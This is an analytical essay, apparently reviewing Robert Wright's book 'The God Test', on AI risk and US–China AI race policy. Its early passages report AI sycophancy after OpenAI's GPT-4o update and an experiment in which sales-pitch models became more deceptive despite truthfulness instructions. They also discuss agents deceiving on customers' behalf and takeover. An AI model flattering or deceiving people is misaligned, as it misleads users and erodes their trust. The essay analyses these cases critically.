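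Wright argues that customers would reward deception and the pursuit of power in AI even if AI had no tendency toward either. He imagines an AI agent negotiating the sale of his next book when no other publisher wants it. Admitting this could invite an offer of one dollar, so he would want the agent to say that he is talking to a lot of people and may be having lunch with a publisher right now. Similarly, a company that tells an agent to maximise its revenue through social media will want one that can spot powerful people and win them over.

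The example conflates discretion with lying. A good human agent can refuse to discuss other offers without inventing a lunch, so an AI that is discreet but never lies could serve a customer well. The agent in the story also deceives the publisher on Wright's behalf, whereas a takeover would require AI to deceive the people it works for, which no customer is looking for.

Flattery is the exception, because people do reward an AI for telling them pleasant things that aren't true. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o using, among other things, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so fawning that the company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the ratings had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but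 the company released the update because users in its trials seemed to like it.

El and Zou's experiment tested deception more directly. They trained models to write sales pitches that appealed to buyers, who were again simulated, and a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but they produced more deception because it sold.

The Finite Ape reviewer accepts that user preferences could shape AI this way but thinks it is too early for them to have done much, since wolves didn't become dogs in a few years. The GPT-4o episode weakens that comparison, because a single update changed the model's manner, and breeders can't change dogs that fast. It also supports a more hopeful view than Wright's. Flattery is easy to see, so people noticed it, complained, and got the old version back. Wright worries more about companies that judge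 an agent only by the final results of a long, complicated strategy, where a lie along the way might never be noticed.

McCluskey thinks selection by users is real, but he doesn't see why it is a bigger danger than the ones Yudkowsky describes, and nothing in Wright's argument shows that it is. Wright told Shapira that the two often converge, since intelligent systems may discover deception for themselves and customers will then encourage it. This makes deceptive AI more likely but no more deadly. Ordinary people do have some control over which systems they use, though they can do very little about the general properties of intelligence.

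### The title and the planetary mind

Wright gives the title of *The God Test* more than one meaning. One is that people may build a superintelligence with the kind of power that religions attribute to gods, and it could turn out to be a good god or a bad one. The meaning he cares about most comes from the Bible, where God often offers salvation if people behave better. Wright thinks AI presents humanity with a test of that sort, though he is agnostic about whether anyone set it.

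To set this test against the whole history of life, Wright turns to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest whose theology the Catholic Church suppressed. Teilhard thought communications technology was linking human minds into a "brain of brains", a third layer that was growing on top of the biosphere as the biosphere had grown on a lifeless planet. This layer is called the "noosphere", a word that dates from 1923 and comes from the Greek for mind. Wright adds that some of the brain's neurons may now be made of silicon. He expects some kind of global brain to form whether people build it carefully or "stumble" into a prison.

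Jacob Bacharach, reviewing the book in The New Republic, calls the evolutionary story "mostly hokum". He argues that evolution has no direction, because bacteria, algae and worms are still thriving and many complex creatures have died out. Wright replies that life has nonetheless produced larger and more complex forms of organisation, and that some steps, such as the move to bodies with many cells, happened several times independently. The survival of bacteria doesn't refute that, since the most complex organisms can become more complex while simple ones carry on. Bacharach also says Wright is convinced that evolution has a purpose, but Wright claims that it has a direction and treats purpose as an open question.

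Even so, nobody can judge how dangerous a particular technology is from a trend in the history of life. Teilhard's idea of the noosphere explains why Wright considers this moment so important, but readers who think the idea is nonsense still have to deal with the risks of unemployment, viruses and hackers.

### The charge of hype

Most of the scepticism Wright meets comes from the left, often from friends. These sceptics suspect that companies talk about AI taking over the world so that people will buy their stock. Wright's best answer, in *The future arrived this week* (2026), is that Anthropic had given its Mythos model to other companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so word would get out if the claims about it were hugely exaggerated. Google in particular competes with Anthropic and had no wish to advertise a rival's superiority. This argument is persuasive about what Mythos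 could do in April 2026, but it doesn't help in judging a company's forecasts, because competitors can't check those.

Bacharach objects instead that talk of gods and devils distracts from what people do with AI. He accepts that it is useful and poses some threat, but he sees it as a tool. He writes that AI needn't be a devil to help the Pentagon launch wars or immigration officers track migrants. Wright largely concedes this, since he ranks disruption and misuse above takeover, though the book's emphasis hides how much the two men agree.

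Wright hopes fear of a common threat can bring people together. Bacharach replies that eighty years of nuclear weapons have made humanity neither wiser nor more cooperative. That goes too far, because the United States and the Soviet Union did sign arms control agreements. But both kept enough weapons to destroy each other, so the agreements are a weak precedent for the global community Wright has in mind.

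Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* praises the book's faith in humanity but calls for scepticism, resistance and democratic control instead of "AI accommodation". Wright wants to slow AI down, so "accommodation" is an odd word for his position. But he expects AI to keep advancing and puts some of his hope in consumers who choose their chatbots wisely, which people who want the public to decide whether to have the technology at all will find inadequate.

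### Delay as a benefit

When AI companies object that a regulation would slow them down, Wright thinks the right response is that this is "a feature, not a bug". His reasoning, which doesn't depend on AI takeover, is that society has to adapt in many ways at once and needs time to do it. The same change does less damage if it arrives over twenty years than over five. Even if every worker eventually finds a new job, the transition is easier if they don't all need one in the same year.

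Slowing down would also delay the benefits of AI, and someone who is ill now may not be able to wait for a cure. Wright partly answers this by saying that people could still find uses for existing models during a pause in training new ones, but any benefits that require better models would still be delayed. He expects haste to do more harm than delay, though he has no figures for either.

Wright has also said little about how to slow AI down. The Finite Ape reviewer found that "slow down and cooperate" was more or less the whole policy, and argued that restraint will be harder than it was with nuclear weapons. Two countries that both give up a bomb may be no worse off, but a country or company that gives up better AI loses profits and useful work every day, so each has a reason to keep developing it in secret.

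In March 2023, Wright called slowing AI "forbiddingly hard" because the companies were racing one another. In 2026 he was pleased that Anthropic had raised the possibility of a slowdown in a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, but exasperated that the company had no plan for one. In his interview with Lichtenberg, he asked whether Anthropic had spent even a hundred dollars on finding out what a slowdown would take.

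He told Shapira that he could support a temporary pause in large training runs only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing to trust that it had stopped. Otherwise, Americans would assume China was carrying on in secret, and some would start demanding preemptive strikes.

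## The case against a US–China AI race

Because of this distrust, Wright thinks AI policy has to begin with foreign policy. In June 2023 he argued in *The Washington Post* that AI, not a second cold war, should be "the organizing principle of U.S. foreign policy". In the newsletter version, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (Wright, 2023), he compared the change he wanted to the one George Kennan started in 1947 with his article arguing for "containing" the Soviet Union. But Wright wanted Washington to engage China rather than confront it.

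Wright opposed a US–China AI race because he expected rules on AI to need intrusive monitoring and frequent revision, both of which are harder for countries that treat each other as enemies. He quoted Hinton, who hoped the two countries would see that they were "in the same boat" and cited US–Soviet arms control as a precedent.

That precedent partly supports him. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear test ban in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, so rivals can make a deal without becoming friendly. But the treaty covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections. Training an AI model is more like an underground test, because it is hard to detect from a distance.

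Two months later, in Nonzero's *AI enlightenment is dawning*, Wright praised a *Foreign Affairs* article by political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. They wrote that AI governance had to be "watertight everywhere", and hoped the United States and China could cooperate on AI despite their other quarrels. Wright complained that this wasn't radical enough. He argued that if the danger was as great as they said, both governments should give less priority to the issues that divided them and seek a broad détente. But a government can agree that AI matters more than anything else and still think it can get only a narrow deal.

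### Amodei's case for staying ahead

Wright's main opponent on this subject is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Wright told Lichtenberg that Amodei's picture of an existential race with China was a "suicidal ideology". But he called Amodei more sincere than most, and distinguishes him from people in Silicon Valley who mention China mainly to avoid regulation.

Amodei set out his strategy in a short part of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay mostly about the good that AI could do. A coalition of democracies would take the lead in AI, win over more and more of the world, and isolate its worst adversaries. Eventually those adversaries would be better off accepting the benefits of AI and choosing to "give up competing with democracies", a phrase Wright read aloud on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* Wright found this alarmingly vague because Amodei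 didn't say what giving up would involve. Corr (2025) is more enthusiastic in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, and hopes AI will defeat censorship so that Chinese people can bring about democratic reform themselves.

Amodei also wrote a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a prominent China hawk who was deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. Anthropic takes a similar position in a paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead and that their advantage in computing power makes this possible.

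*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei describes two fears about a Chinese lead. Chinese projects might lose control of their AI by taking risks that American companies avoid. If they kept control, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. The passage covers both possibilities, although Bauschard accuses Amodei of forgetting, whenever he turns to China, that AI might escape everyone's control. Bauschard's question about what a "lead" means is a stronger objection. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals, energy and trained people to build drones.

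Amodei also wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies in democracies agree on limits and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. However, he thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wanted Washington to work with China on safety while keeping its chip controls. He and Wright both favour a slower pace and talks with Beijing, but they disagree about whether the United States should keep trying to hold China back in the meantime.

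A lot depends on how much time the American lead provides. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. If so, a lead of this size is not enough, and the United States probably needs a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research now, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Like Wright, Lifland puts diplomacy first, but he keeps the race as a fallback.

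### Why both sides race, and when they might stop

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sums up an argument he often hears: America can't slow down unless China does, China won't, and therefore America can't. A simple game, which is not Wright's own and uses invented numbers, shows when this reasoning works. In each pair, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

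| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

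Now suppose a country that races alone has to worry that its rival will attack its data centres before it can win. This fear cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these payoffs, if both countries are holding back, neither gains by racing, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 2. If both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 1. Either situation can last, and which one they end up in depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's view, that China will hold back. For the United States, holding back is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average, while racing is worth 2 whatever China does. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is greater than one half.

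With the original numbers, no amount of trust would help, because racing is worth 1 more at every value of *p*. China's choice under the new numbers depends partly on what it expects America to do, so "China won't slow down" is no longer a fixed fact. Wright has made a similar point about fatalism. In *But China!*, an episode of the Sinica podcast, he and Kuo contrasted cheetahs and gazelles, which are also in an arms race, with a rival who can pick up the phone.

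Some people building AI feel trapped in the original game. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his own work within a year. Liu thought that if he delayed training, other companies would continue and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was writing about companies, but governments can reason the same way.

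### Is a close race stable?

The threat of attack in the second game comes from a real proposal. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argued that a country might sabotage a rival's computers if the rival seemed close to superintelligence, and that fear of this could deter either side from seeking dominance. They called this deterrence "mutually assured AI malfunction", after the mutually assured destruction that helps keep nuclear powers from attacking each other.

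Wright discussed the idea with Hendrycks on his podcast and later explained in the notes to *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction* why it didn't reassure him. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but nobody has agreed what counts as a bid for dominance in AI, so one government can feel threatened by what the other considers mere caution. Wright suspected that chip controls, which Hendrycks and both co-authors support, worried China more than Washington realised. In the game, Americans might see the controls as restraint while China took them as a sign of racing and lowered its estimate of *p*.

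Wright correctly argues that the ambiguity weakens deterrence, but his own argument relies on the same threat of attack. He told Rozenshtein and his own listeners that both countries have nuclear weapons and that, if they expect the winner to gain total dominance, the one slightly behind has a strong incentive to strike first. Hendrycks hopes that knowing this will make leaders cautious, while Wright expects somebody to misjudge the situation. The notes to Wright's podcast support his expectation better than the nuclear analogy supports Hendrycks's hope.

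Wright may have overstated how sudden Amodei expects the final stage to be. He said Amodei "totally subscribes" to the view that a lead of two or three months would become enormous near the threshold. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, read Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as predicting faster progress but no sudden jump, because experiments take time and chips are limited. But by September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI had begun advancing "drastically faster" by helping to build its successors, which is closer to Wright's description of his view. Either way, Wright's argument requires only that both governments believe in the threshold.

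In 2024 China's leaders probably didn't believe what American AI leaders believed about AI. Labenz relayed the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's question of why, if they did, the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips, would still be there. Their disbelief is reassuring only while it lasts. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The essay didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Belief in an intelligence explosion might make Beijing more willing to negotiate or to attack.

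Labenz had also played in a war game set in 2027, at a conference in Berkeley. It ended in war between the United States and China even though the AI systems were fairly benign. One exercise can't show how likely such a war is, but it does show that people can cause a catastrophe without an AI takeover.

### Chip controls and Taiwan

Wright's most specific complaint is that chip controls make a war over Taiwan more likely. Before the controls, both China and the West bought advanced chips from TSMC. A war would almost certainly have disabled its factories, whose machines are delicate and depend on support from a Dutch supplier, so both sides would have lost a valuable supply of chips. The controls ended China's legal access to the best chips, so it now has less to lose from a war. If the AI race became close, China might even want to destroy the factories, because they supply its rival.

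On The Cognitive Revolution, Wright said "you can't argue with the game theory here". He is right that the controls have weakened a deterrent, but he hasn't shown by how much, and it is one of several. Labenz pointed out that modern cars need huge numbers of ordinary chips, many of them from Taiwan. Wright himself listed sanctions and China's economic troubles as reasons for Beijing to hesitate.

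It is also hard to tell how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, reported in July that the Chinese company Moonshot was quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) and wanted tighter controls. Amodei had reacted similarly to DeepSeek's success, which he wrote made the controls "even more existentially important" (*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, quoted by ChinaTalk).

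If Chinese setbacks count as evidence that the controls work and Chinese successes count as evidence that more are needed, no result could count against the policy. But a Chinese model that trails American models by a few months doesn't prove that the controls failed, because it might have matched them without the controls.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may provide a better test. Chinese companies had been avoiding the controls by using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases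 to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to chips abroad.

This is a forecast, and Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harsh. Still, it suggests that a lack of computing power holds Chinese companies back and that controls can slow them once the loopholes close. Wright's claim that the controls push China to build its own chip industry can also be true, since a company that can't rent Nvidia chips has more reason to buy Chinese ones. A few years' delay may be worth a stronger Chinese chip industry to someone who expects superintelligence in two years, but not to someone who expects the rivalry to last for decades.

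Americans who want to stay ahead can still support safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power and that the safety measures under discussion would cost it perhaps 1–2%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks America's advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that he backs three bills to tighten chip controls. Wright can therefore answer people who cite China against every proposed regulation without persuading them to support détente, though he would have to persuade them if he wanted a slowdown longer than the American lead.

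### Does China want to impose its system?

Wright thinks much of the fear of China rests on the assumption, rarely examined in Washington, that Beijing wants other countries to adopt its form of government. He thinks China will do business with anyone and mostly wants trade and votes in international bodies. He suspects Americans are projecting, because their own government does try to spread its system, sometimes by invasion.

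Amodei's writing gives Wright's argument some support. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei favours using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", though he also wants to ban democracies from using it for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that at least one side in this race hopes to change the other's government.

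To challenge his listeners' assumptions, Wright asked them to imagine a Martian deciding which country should not dominate AI. He said China last carried out a "military assault" on a foreign country, his term for invasions and bombings, when it invaded Vietnam in 1979. He said the United States had averaged at least one per president, even counting only attacks that broke international law.

Wright's claim about China is wrong as he put it. In March 1988 Chinese forces attacked Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef in the disputed Spratly Islands, killed 64 of them and took the reef. Chinese troops had also seized hills along the Vietnamese border in 1984. Both were military assaults, though Wright could say that neither was an invasion on the scale of 1979. His comparison still holds, because the American list is much longer.

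However, this doesn't address Amodei's main fear. For most of those years China was too weak to challenge the United States, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with superintelligence. It could also dominate other countries without wanting them to copy its government. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical essay, reports that Amodei worries about AI-controlled drones and total surveillance, and both would be frightening in the hands of a government that cared only about its own power. Beijing also wants to rule Taiwan, which it considers part of China.

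### What Wright would do instead

Wright wants more international governance but not a world government. A deadly virus or a self-spreading hacking program can cross any border, so each country needs to know that nobody elsewhere is building certain kinds of AI. But he thinks concentrated power is especially dangerous with AI, and most dangerous at the global level, where a totalitarian state would have no competitors. So he would keep the arrangements as decentralised as possible, give every nation a say, and leave Washington and Beijing to settle whatever they can between themselves.

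Wright accepts that tense rivals can make some deals, but doubts that a few separate agreements will be enough. Besides formal inspections, he wants "organic transparency", the knowledge one country gains about another by being fully engaged and on good terms with it. This would help governments judge each other's intentions. It is much less likely to reveal a secret training run in a guarded building, so finding one would still depend mostly on inspectors.

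Good terms with China require cognitive empathy, which Wright thinks American officials often lack. He cites Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, who criticised Trump for not rebuking Beijing over its treatment of its neighbours. Wright answered that the Chinese would have laughed, because American forces had just attacked Venezuela and Iran. Labenz saw something similar in Berkeley when he asked a former national security official how China would respond to the American strategy and got no good answer.

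Wright brings up meditation because he thinks desire causes most bias. According to McCluskey's review on Bayesian Investor, Wright doubts that lessons in spotting fallacies will help much, since people easily spot them when they want to. Meditation has helped him notice the tribal motives behind his own judgements, though he says it isn't the only way.

Rozenshtein asked how rivals could start cooperating. He said that even extreme hawks would like cooperation, just as the nuclear strategists of the early Cold War would have liked to get rid of all the bombs, but they lacked institutions that made it safe to cooperate. Wright replied by describing the biases that hinder cooperation, which explains why it is hard but not how to begin it.

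Empathy can't fill that gap, because in the game it would help each country estimate *p* more accurately, but the accurate figure might be low. A government that understood its rival perfectly might find that the rival was determined to win, much as a better understanding of Hitler would have given Chamberlain reason to refuse him.

McCluskey, who has meditated for about 20 years, agrees that meditation helps people moderate their tribal feelings. He doubts that hardened political leaders will change in time to prevent a catastrophe. He says he would expect no such change in normal times, but he has some hope because the times are strange and an outside threat can unite people.

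Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, has a smaller suggestion that doesn't require a change in attitude. He wants the West to find ways to show China that Western AI development is benign. Labenz agreed, but said this would be easier if that development were actually benign.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

In June 2026 Wright told Lichtenberg that a renewed US–China dialogue on AI safety gave him some hope. After a summit in September, the United States announced a formal dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

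China's record of the meeting is short, and *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement mentioned the military agreement. The new promise extends Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command.

The rule restricting China's use of foreign data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Beijing kept talking anyway, as Amodei would have predicted, and this makes the broad détente Wright demands look less necessary, at least for modest agreements. But both Wright's slowdown and the last step of Amodei's plan depend on each government being able to check whether the other has slowed its training of new models, and neither has announced a way to do this.
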